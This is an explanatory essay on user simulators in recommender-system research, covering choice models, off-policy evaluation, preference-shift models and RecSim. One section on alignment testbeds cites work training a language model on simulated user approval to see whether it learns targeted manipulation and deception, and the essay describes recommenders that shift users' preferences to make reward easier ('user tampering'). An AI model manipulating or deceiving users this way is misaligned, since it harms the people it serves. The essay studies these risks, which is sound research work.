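# User simulators in recommender-system research and what they teach about testing AI alignment

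## What user simulators are and why recommender researchers build them

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as the videos on a home page or the next song in a playlist. A user simulator is a program that takes the person's place. It receives what the system shows and returns a click, a rating or a typed message, so researchers can run thousands of interactions without human participants. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, describe the goal as an agent that can reproduce whatever a given user might do while attempting a given task on a given system. Some simulators follow rules written by a researcher. Others are statistical models fitted to records of real behaviour, and the newest are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, instructed to act like a shopper or a patient.

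*Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues, 2022) cites a count in which about 27% of recommender papers at leading conferences between 2017 and 2021 used or discussed synthetic data and simulation. Researchers build simulators partly for commercial reasons, since a simulator is a cheap place to try out a new algorithm. They also worry that a recommender may change what a person wants over many interactions.

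### The interaction loop

Most simulators of this kind share a few working parts. In the notation of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a user at step $t$ has preferences $u_t$, which form part of a larger internal state $z_t$. One turn of the loop then runs as follows:

1. The recommender's *policy*, the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed, produces a *slate* $s_t$, the set of items shown together.
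2. The user chooses an item $x_t$. A *choice model* turns the preferences and the slate into a probability for each item, and the simulator draws one at random with those probabilities.
3. The user's state changes from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$ according to a *transition model*. Interest in a topic might rise after a good video, or patience might run down.
4. The policy receives the choice, adds it to its record of past slates and choices, and picks the next slate.

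The policy observes only the simulated user's choices and never the state behind them, which is why researchers call the state *latent*. The researcher who wrote the simulator can inspect that state at any time. This is a large part of the simulator's appeal, because real interactions never reveal a person's true preferences.

Carroll and colleagues treat the choice model as known and the transition model as unknown. This is reasonable, since economists have studied for decades how people choose from a menu, while it is much less settled how the menu changes them.

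### From preferences to choices

Researchers usually write a user's preferences as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature of the content. Every item has a vector of the same length, and its value to the user is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, if the features are cooking and politics, a user with preferences (2, 1) values a pure cooking video, (1, 0), at 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and a pure politics video, (0, 1), at 1.

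The usual next step is the multinomial logit rule, which Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, describe as probably the most common model of choice. If item $j$ has value $v_j$, the probability of choosing it from slate $A$ is

$$P(j \mid A) = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{\ell \in A} e^{v_\ell}}$$

For the two videos, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, which add up to 10.11. The user picks cooking with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, and politics with probability 27%. People can also ignore a slate, so modellers add a "null item" for choosing nothing. A null item with a value of 0 adds $e^0 = 1$ to the sum, and the probabilities become 67% for cooking, 24% for politics and 9% for neither.

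If the transition model raises the cooking entry from 2 to 2.5 after the user watches the cooking video, the chance of the user picking cooking next time from the original two-item slate is 82%. The policy has received only one click.

A single click is weak evidence of a user's preferences. A user with preferences (3, 2) would choose between these two videos in the same proportions as the user with (2, 1), because those proportions depend only on the difference in value. The two users differ in how often they choose neither video, about 3.5% of the time for the user with (3, 2) and 9% for the user with (2, 1). So what a policy or a researcher can infer about preferences depends on the assumed choice rule. One alternative is a cascade model, in which the user scans a list from the top and stops at the first item that appeals enough.

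### Short and long horizons

A *myopic* policy maximises the immediate response, such as the chance of a click on the current slate. A *long-horizon* policy maximises the total response over many steps. Designers usually weight a response $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma = 0$ makes the policy myopic, because only the immediate response then has any weight.

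Suppose a cooking video yields 2 units of engagement every time and leaves the user unchanged. A politics video yields 1 unit the first time, but it hooks the user, and every later one yields 3. A myopic policy always shows cooking. Over an endless series of steps, cooking is worth $2/(1-\gamma)$ and politics is worth $(1+2\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, so a long-horizon policy shows politics if $\gamma$ exceeds one half. It accepts less engagement at first because the politics video makes the user easier to engage later.

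That sum does not distinguish a user who has discovered a welcome new interest from one who has developed a compulsion. Jain and colleagues present long-horizon training as a way to probe a user's interests and improve satisfaction, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same objective rewards changing users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Myopic training removes the reward for planning such a change, though a myopic policy can still cause one by accident.

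Designers usually train long-horizon policies by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts towards the actions that brought more reward. This takes many trials because there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick a slate of ten items from a catalogue of a thousand, people's responses are noisy, and the reward for a good decision may arrive much later. Researchers built *Virtual-Taobao* (2018), a simulator of Alibaba's shopping site, because running that many trials on the live site was infeasible.

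### What stored logs leave out

Companies already have enormous records of what they showed users and what users clicked, but nobody can tell from those records whether a user would have clicked on a video that never appeared. *Double Clipping* (2023) explains that the system observes no reward for any action that the old policy did not select.

Statisticians can partly repair this by reweighting, a method known as off-policy evaluation. Call the policy that collected the data $\pi_l$ and the candidate policy $\pi_t$. The standard estimate of the candidate's value, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, take as their starting point, is

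$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_t(A_i \mid X_i)}{\pi_l(A_i \mid X_i)} R_i$$

where $X_i$ is the user and the circumstances, $A_i$ the item shown and $R_i$ the response. If the old policy showed politics 10% of the time and the candidate would show it 50% of the time, each logged response to politics counts five times over. If the old policy never showed politics, the denominator is zero and there are no responses to reweight. This is no rare corner case. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) notes that in a large film or music catalogue the old policy may have given only a small percentage of items any chance of appearing.

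Even when the old policy could have recommended any item, its logs give more precise estimates for new policies that resemble it. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a candidate policy that recommends only the best ten. A thousand records from a personalised policy, which favoured items with high estimated appeal, gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose uniformly at random.

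The difficulty compounds when researchers study preference change. Douglas and colleagues treat each recommendation as a separate event that gets an immediate response and leaves the user unchanged. To learn how a long run of politics videos affects a user, an analyst needs data from users who received such a run. If draws are independent, ten politics videos in a row occur once in ten billion ten-video sequences under the 10% policy and about once in a thousand under the 50% policy. Because the weights multiply at each step, one such sequence would count nearly ten million times.

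Earlier recommendations have also shaped the behaviour in the logs, a problem that Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. A researcher who treats those clicks as a record of what people like is partly measuring the effects of the old algorithm.

### Why not experiment on real people

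The direct alternative to a simulator is an A/B test, in which a company gives a new policy to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. The test shows what effect the policy had during the trial, but it is slow. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) mentions learning steps that last several months in areas with infrequent interactions, such as healthcare or advertising. At one month per step, a thousand steps would take over eighty years. Live trials also expose users to bad recommendations, since a learning system has to try them to find out that they are bad. Stavinova and colleagues observe that an experimenter on a live platform also cannot set users' preferences or market conditions to see what difference they make.

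The ethical problem may be the hardest of all when the feared outcome is manipulation. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (April 2025) reported on a study by University of Zurich researchers in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. For months, the researchers posted AI-written comments to see whether they changed minds. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers checked every comment by hand for harmful content, but they told nobody that an AI had written them, because they said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but maintained that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study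 one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

That study only measured persuasion. To study whether a system *learns* to manipulate, researchers would have to let it keep learning on real people until it harmed some of them or the researchers were satisfied that it wouldn't harm anyone. Getting participants' informed consent would probably spoil the result.

Simulation avoids these problems but has limits of its own. Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, places research methods on a spectrum from fixed datasets, through resampled and synthetic data, to full simulation of users and system together. Moving along this spectrum gives researchers more control over the conditions but weakens the connection to observed behaviour. Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, in *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, state plainly that simulation results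 describe a model, not a real platform. They still favour simulation because a snapshot of a live platform misses feedback that builds up over time.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and induced preference shift

Writers on recommenders often use *filter bubble* and *echo chamber* interchangeably, but the feedback loop between system and user helps to distinguish them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) reserves *filter bubble* for the system serving a limited selection of content. It uses *echo chamber* for an effect on the user, whose interest in or aversion to an item or category grows stronger with repeated exposure.

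*Induced preference shift* is a broader term for any change in preferences that the system's output causes, in any direction. If the policy stops showing politics to the user with preferences (2, 1) and those preferences don't change, the user is in a filter bubble with no preference shift, and will pick politics 27% of the time once it returns. If seeing only cooking moves the preferences to (2.5, 1), that figure falls to 18%, and the user is in an echo chamber in Jiang and colleagues' sense. A user who moves from (2, 1) to (1, 2) after seeing a balanced slate every day has shifted a lot, even though their exposure never narrowed. A shift is called *user tampering* when the policy causes it because the shift makes later reward easier to get.

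People's tastes change anyway, so saying that a recommender caused a change requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare users under a recommendation policy with the same users under random recommendations, which they offer as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

Definitions vary a good deal in other work. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) defines an echo chamber socially, as a structure whose members have actively excluded and discredited other voices. A simulator with one user and a list of videos cannot represent this, because it concerns whom people trust. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe a filter bubble as narrowing exposure that also homogenises interests, which combines two of the effects above. Two studies of "filter bubbles" may therefore have measured different things.

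### The same problem in AI alignment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. An *alignment testbed* is an artificial environment for finding out whether a system learns or shows unwanted behaviour. Researchers who build testbeds for manipulation face the same problem as recommender researchers, because the system needs an opportunity to manipulate someone but should not be tested on real people. Logs are little help because a new model has not had any conversations yet.

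Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on approval from simulated users to see whether it would learn to exploit them. They note that developers can train language models on live users or simulated ones, and that both practices are already standard for recommenders. Other testbeds examine a finished product without training it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used scripted personas to talk to the companion chatbot Replika about subjects such as self-harm and disordered eating. It recruited no human participants, to avoid putting vulnerable people at risk.

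### Three uses of a simulator

How realistic a simulated user has to be depends on what the researcher wants from it.

The least demanding use of a simulator is to demonstrate a mechanism. Winecoff and colleagues give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a single simple preference among the simulated residents is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. The model hardly resembles a real city, but it doesn't need to, because the argument is only that such a preference *can* have that effect. The argument would be undermined if the result came from some incidental setting. Ekstrand's remedy is to change the assumptions and run the simulation again; if a modest change reverses the finding, it is tentative.

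A second use is to compare policies. The simulator can get the amount of clicking wrong as long as it ranks the policies correctly. Balog and Zhai's earlier *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) stresses sensitivity, the ability to tell one system from another. Errors that affect both policies equally tend to cancel, but not when one policy has trained against the simulator and overfitted to its quirks, a risk *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns about. The choice of simulator also matters. *SimRec* (2026), a paper on a shopping recommender, swapped the language model that played the users and kept everything else the same. With one replacement, the recommender placed slightly more of the relevant products in its top hundred (up 0.78 percentage points) but ranked the right product first less often (down 1.66 points).

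Predicting how a system will perform in deployment is the most demanding use of a simulator. The US Army Corps of Engineers did this in the 1950s, when it used a hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated with measurements from the bay, to judge a proposed dam. Few recommender simulators are meant for this kind of prediction. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), who introduced a widely known Google simulation toolkit in *RECSIM*, state that they do not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in the toolkit.

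*UserArena* (2026) shows that a simulator can pick the better of two policies and still be far off on the size of the difference. The researchers took two ranking policies that a shopping platform had already compared in a live A/B test, ran the same pair in eight simulators, and divided each simulated difference in click rate by the real one, so a perfect prediction would score 1. The best simulator scored 0.71, a version of GPT-6 scored 2.15, and a small open model scored 0.004. All eight ratios were positive, so every simulator favoured the policy that won the live test, although 0.004 is close to no effect. Seven of the eight predictions were off by more than half the true effect. The test covered one pair of policies and measured clicks, which a platform records automatically. To check a predicted shift in preferences the same way, researchers would first need a measure of real users'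 preferences, which clicks alone do not provide.

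## Mathematical models of how recommendations change preferences

Because theorists have no direct measure of preferences, they have mostly assumed a model of how preferences change and proved what follows from it. Their results conflict, mostly because the models assume different rules. In some models interest moves to an extreme, while in others users get bored or their interest returns to normal.

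### Interest as a dynamical system

Jiang and colleagues describe a user's interest in an item at step $t$ by a number $\mu_t$, which is large and positive for a strong interest and negative for an aversion. They treat it as a dynamical system, meaning that each value depends on the one before. For a single item that the recommender keeps showing, the simplest version is

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

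where $k$ sets how strongly present interest feeds into future interest and $b$ is a constant push. Interest stays put at exactly one value, $m = -b/k$. Subtracting $m$ from both sides gives

$$\mu_{t+1} - m = (1+k)(\mu_t - m)$$

so each showing multiplies the distance from $m$ by $1+k$. If $k$ is positive, the distance grows without limit. If $k$ lies between −2 and 0, the distance shrinks to nothing.

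Suppose an election has temporarily raised the earlier user's interest in politics from 1 to 2, while $m$ is still 1. Their interest in cooking stays at 2, and the recommender offers the same two videos at every step. The table shows how this user changes under a reinforcing rule ($k = 0.2$) and under a rule that pulls back towards the baseline ($k = -0.2$).

| Step | Interest in politics, reinforcing | Chance of picking politics | Interest in politics, pulling back | Chance of picking politics |
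|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.20 | 55% | 1.80 | 45% |
| 2 | 2.44 | 61% | 1.64 | 41% |
| 3 | 2.73 | 67% | 1.51 | 38% |
| 4 | 3.07 | 75% | 1.41 | 36% |
| 5 | 3.49 | 82% | 1.33 | 34% |

In the long run, the user picks politics every time under the first rule and 27% of the time under the second, the same rate as before the election. The starting point and the recommendations are identical under both rules, so the whole difference comes from the sign of $k$. Over steps 1 to 5, the user picks politics 3.4 times on average under the first rule and 1.9 times under the second, so five clicks from one person could easily fit either rule.

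People may well have both tendencies. If reinforcement contributes 0.2 to $k$ and the pull towards the baseline contributes −0.25, the total is −0.05 and interest returns to the baseline. If the pull contributes only −0.15, the total is 0.05 and interest moves further and further from the baseline. A modeller therefore needs to know which effect is stronger, not just that both exist.

### When interest runs to an extreme

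Jiang and colleagues' main theorems cover a more general rule, $\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + f(\mu_t, \xi_t)$, where $\xi_t$ is random noise and $f$ can be almost any function. They call interest *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1, its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds every bound. It is *strongly degenerate* if, with probability 1, the distance eventually exceeds every bound and stays above it.

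Weak degeneracy requires only a threshold at or above which interest always has a chance of rising, and at or below which it always has a chance of falling. From anywhere inside a fixed range, a long enough run of steps in the same direction then takes interest out of the range. Such a run may be very unlikely, but its probability never falls below some positive number, so it eventually happens if the process continues forever.

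Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps have a maximum size and that, once interest is far enough from zero, the *average* step points away from zero by at least some fixed amount. This drift then outweighs the noise, so each time interest leaves a sufficiently wide band around zero, it has a better than even chance of never returning.

Jiang and colleagues call these conditions very mild, but the first is so mild that we learn little about people from a model that meets it. Their own simulation is an example. The simulated user clicks on an item with probability $\phi(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. A click changes interest by $\delta$ and a non-click changes it by $-\delta$, so the average step is $\delta\,(2\phi(\mu) - 1)$. When $\delta$ is positive, the average step points away from zero and interest runs to an extreme. But the researchers drew $\delta$ for each item uniformly between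 −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest and the average step points back towards zero. With $\delta = -0.01$, interest in the long run is within about 0.2 of zero 95% of the time. It is still weakly degenerate, because it would eventually pass any bound, though this could take an astronomically long time. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, but this is true only of the items with positive $\delta$.

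### What the recommender controls

In this model the recommender cannot alter the user's rule. It can only decide how often each item appears, and so how fast interest moves. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders on a catalogue of 100 items, showing five at a time for 5,000 steps:

- *Random* chose items uniformly.
- *Oracle* knew the user's current interests and showed the five highest.
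- *Optimal Oracle* knew $\delta$ and showed the five items with the largest values.
- *UCB* and *Thompson sampling* are standard bandit algorithms, which learn from clicks while still trying options they are unsure about.

Optimal Oracle moved interests fastest by a wide margin, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. All except Random soon narrowed what they showed to about five items. Optimal Oracle also collects the most clicks in the long run, because it picks the items whose appeal grows fastest with clicking. If people's interests really changed this way, a recommender that planned far enough ahead to maximize clicks would push them to extremes as quickly as possible.

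Some of the obvious remedies did poorly. Adding a little random error to Oracle's rankings sped up the drift, because the errors led Oracle to items that reinforced interests faster. Only larger errors slowed the drift. Recommending items at random still moved interests to extremes, but slowly.

A steady supply of new items did help, because the recommender never had to show any one of them endlessly. Random and UCB stopped the drift when the catalogue grew in proportion to the square root of time. Thompson sampling did so only when the catalogue grew in proportion to time, and neither oracle stopped it at any growth rate tested.

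### Amplification through the recommender's estimate

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat every item as separate, whereas a real recommender uses a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their recommender keeps an estimated preference vector $u_t$ and gives an item with features $x$ the score $s = u_t \cdot x$. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\phi(s)$. The user's true probability is

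$$\pi_t(x) = \phi(s) + \gamma\,a(s)\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = K s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity. The factor $a(s)$ keeps the total between 0 and 1; it equals $1-\phi(s)$ for positive scores and $\phi(s)$ for negative ones. The constant $K \approx 2.33$ keeps $r$ between −1 and 1. The psychological assumption is that exposure somewhat strengthens people's existing likes and dislikes. The effect shrinks at very high or low scores, where opinions are already firm.

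Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and an item's score is 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. After seeing more likes than it predicted, the system raises the score. The true chance depends on the score, so it rises too, and the prediction is again too low. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items' features cover every dimension of taste, the expected update lengthens $u_t$ at every step. The only exception is $u = 0$, where the system predicts 50% for every item and the expected update is zero. From any other starting point, $u_t$ moves away from zero.

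*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) questions this model's causal structure, because the system's estimate, $u_t$, acts directly on the user's true preferences. A change in $u_t$ alters the user's taste even for items they have never seen, whereas a real system's estimate can influence someone only through what the system shows them.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week trial at Facebook, with 37,000 users in each group. They cut the ranking scores of videos with borderline nudity to a tenth for people who had been seeing a lot of it. The treated users saw less of it and interacted with content up to 2% more. This is evidence for the remedy, but the trial did not measure whether the earlier exposure had changed anyone's preferences.

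### Moving towards what one already likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent preferences as a direction instead of an amount. The user's preferences $p_t$ and the recommended item $q_t$ are both vectors of length 1, and

$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1} \rVert}$$

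The dot product $p_t \cdot q_t$ measures how much the user likes the item, and $\eta$ sets how impressionable they are. The second equation scales the result back to length 1. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, which psychologists call biased assimilation.

If the recommender repeats one item, the user's preferences converge on it, or on its exact opposite if they disliked it at the start. Each showing multiplies the part of $p_t$ that lies along the item by $1+\eta$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so rescaling shrinks the rest. With $\eta = 0.2$, five cooking videos move a user's preferences from 37 degrees away from pure cooking to 17 degrees away.

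Such a user is very easy to please, because repetition turns any item they mildly like into a favourite. Across a population, people's preferences cluster around the items the system picks for them, and the variety within each cluster disappears. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse" and distinguish it from polarisation. In earlier work with the same rule, populations split into two opposing groups when everybody saw the same content, so polarisation in this model doesn't require personalisation.

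They then ask how a recommender could avoid changing a user's preferences. Always showing the available item closest to those preferences fails unless the match is perfect, because the user drifts towards the item. Randomly mixing items from different sides of what the user prefers can keep those preferences roughly constant, but only if the catalogue is varied enough, the user becomes less impressionable over time, and the recommender knows or can work out the original preferences.

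### Averaging

A third family of rules moves the user a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever appears, liked or not. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, apply this to a news reader whose opinion $o(t)$ lies between −1 and 1. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes theirs as one of the first models of the full loop. Each article takes a position $p(t)$ of either −1 or +1, and

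$$o(t+1) = \alpha\,o(0) + \beta\,o(t) + \gamma\,p(t)$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1 and set how much influence the reader's original view, their current view and the new article each have. The reader clicks with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,o(t)\,p(t)$, so they are more likely to click on an article that agrees with their current view. The recommender usually shows whichever position has had the better click rate so far, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it shows the other one.

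Because each new opinion is a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1, it can never leave that range. If the recommender settles on positive articles, the expected opinion approaches

$$\frac{\alpha\,o(0) + \gamma\,(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

and if it settles on negative ones, the plus sign becomes a minus. In one of the paper's settings ($\alpha = \gamma = 0.15$, $\beta = 0.7$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$), a reader starts at 0.3. A feed with equal numbers of both positions would bring them to 0.15 on average. The personalised feed takes them to 0.6 or to −0.3, depending on which side it settles on. So a few chance clicks early on can send a mildly favourable reader to the opposite side, as happened in one of the simulated runs.

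The influence also raises the click rate, from 50% with the balanced feed to 77% if the reader ends at 0.6 or about 64% if they end at −0.3. Raising $\varepsilon$ reduces both the distortion and the click rate.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, drop the pull of the original view:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,r_t$$

Opinions $x_t$ now run from 0 to 1, and each new opinion is a weighted average of the old opinion and the content shown, with weight $\alpha$ on the content. The recommender shows $r_t = 1$ to anyone above 0.5 and $r_t = 0$ to everyone else, so users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 end up at 1 and 0. They reach these extremes because the recommender shows only extreme content, not because of runaway interest. If it always showed either user 0.6, that user would settle at 0.6.

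Replacing 20% of recommendations with randomly drawn content keeps opinions from reaching the endpoints, although the content shown to a user on the upper side still averages about 0.9. De Pasquale and colleagues add that people engage with posts that enrage them as well as posts they agree with. A recommender that exploited outrage would show this user opposing content, and the same averaging rule would pull their opinion back across the middle.

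### Satiation

None of these rules allows for getting tired of something. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level $s_t$, which rises when the item appears and fades when it rests. Leaving out random noise,

$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}), \qquad \text{enjoyment} = b - \lambda s_t$$

where $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the item appeared at the previous step and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is the share of satiation that carries over, $b$ is the enjoyment of a fresh item and $\lambda$ is the strength of the effect. With $b = 3$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 3$, four showings in a row bring enjoyment of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. After two steps of rest the item is worth 2.3 again.

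In this model, a recommender that maximizes only the next response doesn't necessarily create a filter bubble. If all items have the same parameters, it cycles through the whole catalogue, because the item shown least recently is always the most enjoyable. Liu and colleagues prove that this is also the best long-run policy. When items differ, the short-sighted policy can recommend a favourite too often, when holding it back would have made it more enjoyable later. In both cases, satiation changes what the user wants next but leaves their underlying preference $b$ unchanged.

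### Which rule describes people

Each theorem shows what follows if people obey its rule, and the support for the rule comes mostly from other work. Rossi and colleagues cite experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after discussion, but reading a news feed is different from discussing something with other people. Dean and Morgenstern take their rule from earlier models of opinion polarisation. They mention rabbit holes and boredom as signs that content changes preferences, but note that boredom works against their rule. Liu and colleagues point to shoppers who keep switching brands even after researchers account for price and promotion.

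Curmei and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to base these models on psychology. Their version of the averaging rule represents *mere exposure*, the finding that people come to like what they encounter often. In one experiment, participants repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products, and each extra showing raised the rated attractiveness of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. Their pull-back rule represents *hedonic adaptation*, the return of happiness to its usual level. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the ten-second and one-minute marks, and enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

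So experiments support forces in both directions. Their net effect over months of recommendations depends on their relative size, which studies lasting seconds or days can't determine. Curmei and colleagues also don't claim that their formulas fit real recommender data. When they modelled reinforcement by pleasant surprises, the simulated user's interest swung up and down repeatedly under some recommenders. They knew of no such pattern in the psychological literature and suggested that the formula might be wrong.

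They apply the same standard to the amplification models, arguing that unlimited interest in one kind of content isn't a plausible prediction. This is a fair complaint about the linear rule with positive $k$, but it is less damaging to Jiang and colleagues' general result, which also holds on a bounded scale, where interest approaches the end of the scale instead of infinity. It is harder to tell whether a real user's average step points outwards at all, because none of these papers measured preferences before and after a run of recommendations.

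Anyone who writes a simulator has to choose a rule for how preferences change. RecSim builds one into its simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues' simulated users drift towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. The rule also affects which measurements a researcher can trust. Curmei and colleagues tested a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's preferences have just moved. It does worse than a standard policy when preferences are fixed, but under the mere-exposure rule it achieves more engagement and more varied consumption because it keeps pushing the user towards new tastes. To a researcher who measured only engagement and diversity, this would look like an improvement.

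## RecSim and other hand-written simulators

RecSim is a toolkit for building simulated users and the platforms that serve them. Google researchers released it in 2019 so that reinforcement learning researchers could test recommenders that plan over many steps. It comes with several ready-made environments, and a developer can replace almost any part of them, including the rule for how users' preferences change. These environments are hand-written, meaning a person chose the formulas and numbers instead of fitting them to records of real behaviour.

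### The parts and who observes what

In the RecSim paper, Ie and colleagues build each environment from separate models. The user model draws new users from a probability distribution over features such as interests, satisfaction and free time. It also contains the transition model. The document model draws items with features such as topic, length and quality. RecSim calls these items documents even when they are videos or songs. The choice model is separate from both. The recommender is outside the environment and only picks slates.

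The developer decides who can observe each feature. The choice model uses all of the user's features, but only the document features a person could see before opening the document. For example, a user might see a video's topic before clicking but learn its quality only by watching. Quality then affects the user's satisfaction but not whether they click. The recommender may have access to the video's quality through other people's reactions, but not to this user's satisfaction.

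One turn takes six steps:

1. The simulator fetches the user's state from the user model and a set of candidate documents from the document model.
2. It passes the candidates and the observable part of the user's state to the recommender.
3. The recommender returns a slate.
4. The simulator passes the slate and the user's full state, including the hidden part, to the choice model.
5. The choice model draws a response, such as a click on one document or on none.
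6. The simulator sends the response to the user model, which updates the user's state, and to the recommender, which can learn from it.

The turns repeat until the user leaves or the session reaches a set length, and then a new user arrives. Because RecSim simulates users one at a time and independently, it can model how one person's tastes change but not how people influence each other.

### One step of the interest-evolution environment

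RecSim's best-documented environment comes from Ie and colleagues' paper on slate recommendation, which used it to test SlateQ, a method for learning which slates work best in the long run. The environment has 20 topics, 6 of high average quality and 14 of low, and each document belongs to one topic. A user's interest in each topic is a number between −1 and 1 that starts at a random value. The recommender picks three documents out of ten candidates. It can observe the user's interests and each document's quality, but not how much time the user has left.

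Suppose the slate holds a cooking video, a politics video and a sports video, and the user's interests in the three topics are 0.5, 0.8 and −0.4. Under the multinomial logit rule, with a value of 0 for choosing nothing, the user has a 30% chance of picking cooking, 40% politics, 12% sports and 18% nothing.

The choice also uses up some of the user's time budget, which starts at 200 units. Watching a video uses 4 units minus about 1.06 times the video's quality, and ignoring the slate uses half a unit. If the cooking video has quality 2, it uses about 1.9 units, while a politics video with quality −2 uses about 6.1. A user who watched only such cooking videos would get through about 106 before leaving, compared with about 33 for a user who watched only such politics videos. A long-horizon policy can therefore gain by building up the user's interest in cooking, even though politics is more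 likely to get the next click.

Say the user picks cooking. The paper gives the change in interest $I$ as

$$\Delta(I) = (-y\,|I| + y)\cdot(-I), \qquad y = 0.3$$

Interest becomes $I + \Delta$ with probability $(1+I)/2$ and $I - \Delta$ with probability $(1-I)/2$. For an interest in cooking of $I = 0.5$, $\Delta$ is 0.15 × −0.5 = −0.075, so the interest falls to 0.425 with probability 75% and rises to 0.575 with probability 25%. But according to the accompanying text, positive interests are more likely to become more positive. The formula matches the text for dislikes, where an interest of −0.5 drops to −0.575 with probability 75%. As printed, the rule tends to weaken likes and strengthen dislikes, which is almost certainly a mistake. The RecSim paper reprints the same formula for $\Delta$.

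Replacing $-I$ with its absolute value fixes the sign, but a neutral interest of exactly 0 still never moves. The text says that neutral interests change more than entrenched ones. Dropping the factor would fit both statements.

| Version of the formula | Interest after watching (75% chance) | Interest after watching (25% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.463 |
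| Absolute value of the last factor | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.538 |
| Without the last factor | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.575 |

A researcher who rebuilt the environment from the printed formula would get users whose likes fade with exposure instead of growing as intended. The sign of $k$ makes the same difference in Jiang and colleagues' model, and it determines whether interest settles down or becomes extreme.

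Ie and colleagues wanted to see how their methods "learn to influence user interests", and they made satisfaction in the environment depend entirely on document quality. High-quality documents both please users and keep them on the platform longer, so the kinds of influence that earn the recommender the most reward mostly help users. To test for manipulation, a researcher would have to add topics that hold people's attention but leave them worse off.

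### The probability of a session

Since each part of RecSim is a probability distribution, the probability of a whole session is a product of the parts. Each step $t$ contributes

$$p(D_t)\; p(A_t \mid D_t, H_{t-1})\; p(c_t \mid A_t, z_{t-1})\; p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, A_t, c_t)\; p(o_t \mid z_t)$$

From left to right, the terms are the probabilities of the candidate documents $D_t$, of the slate $A_t$ given the candidates and the observed history $H_{t-1}$, of the user's choice $c_t$, of the user's new state $z_t$, and of the recommender's observation $o_t$ of that state. The probability of a session as the recommender observes it is the product of these terms over all steps and the probabilities of the starting values, summed over every possible sequence of hidden states.

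Only the second term depends on the recommender, so a researcher can swap one policy for another without changing anything about the users. Stored logs cannot provide this comparison.

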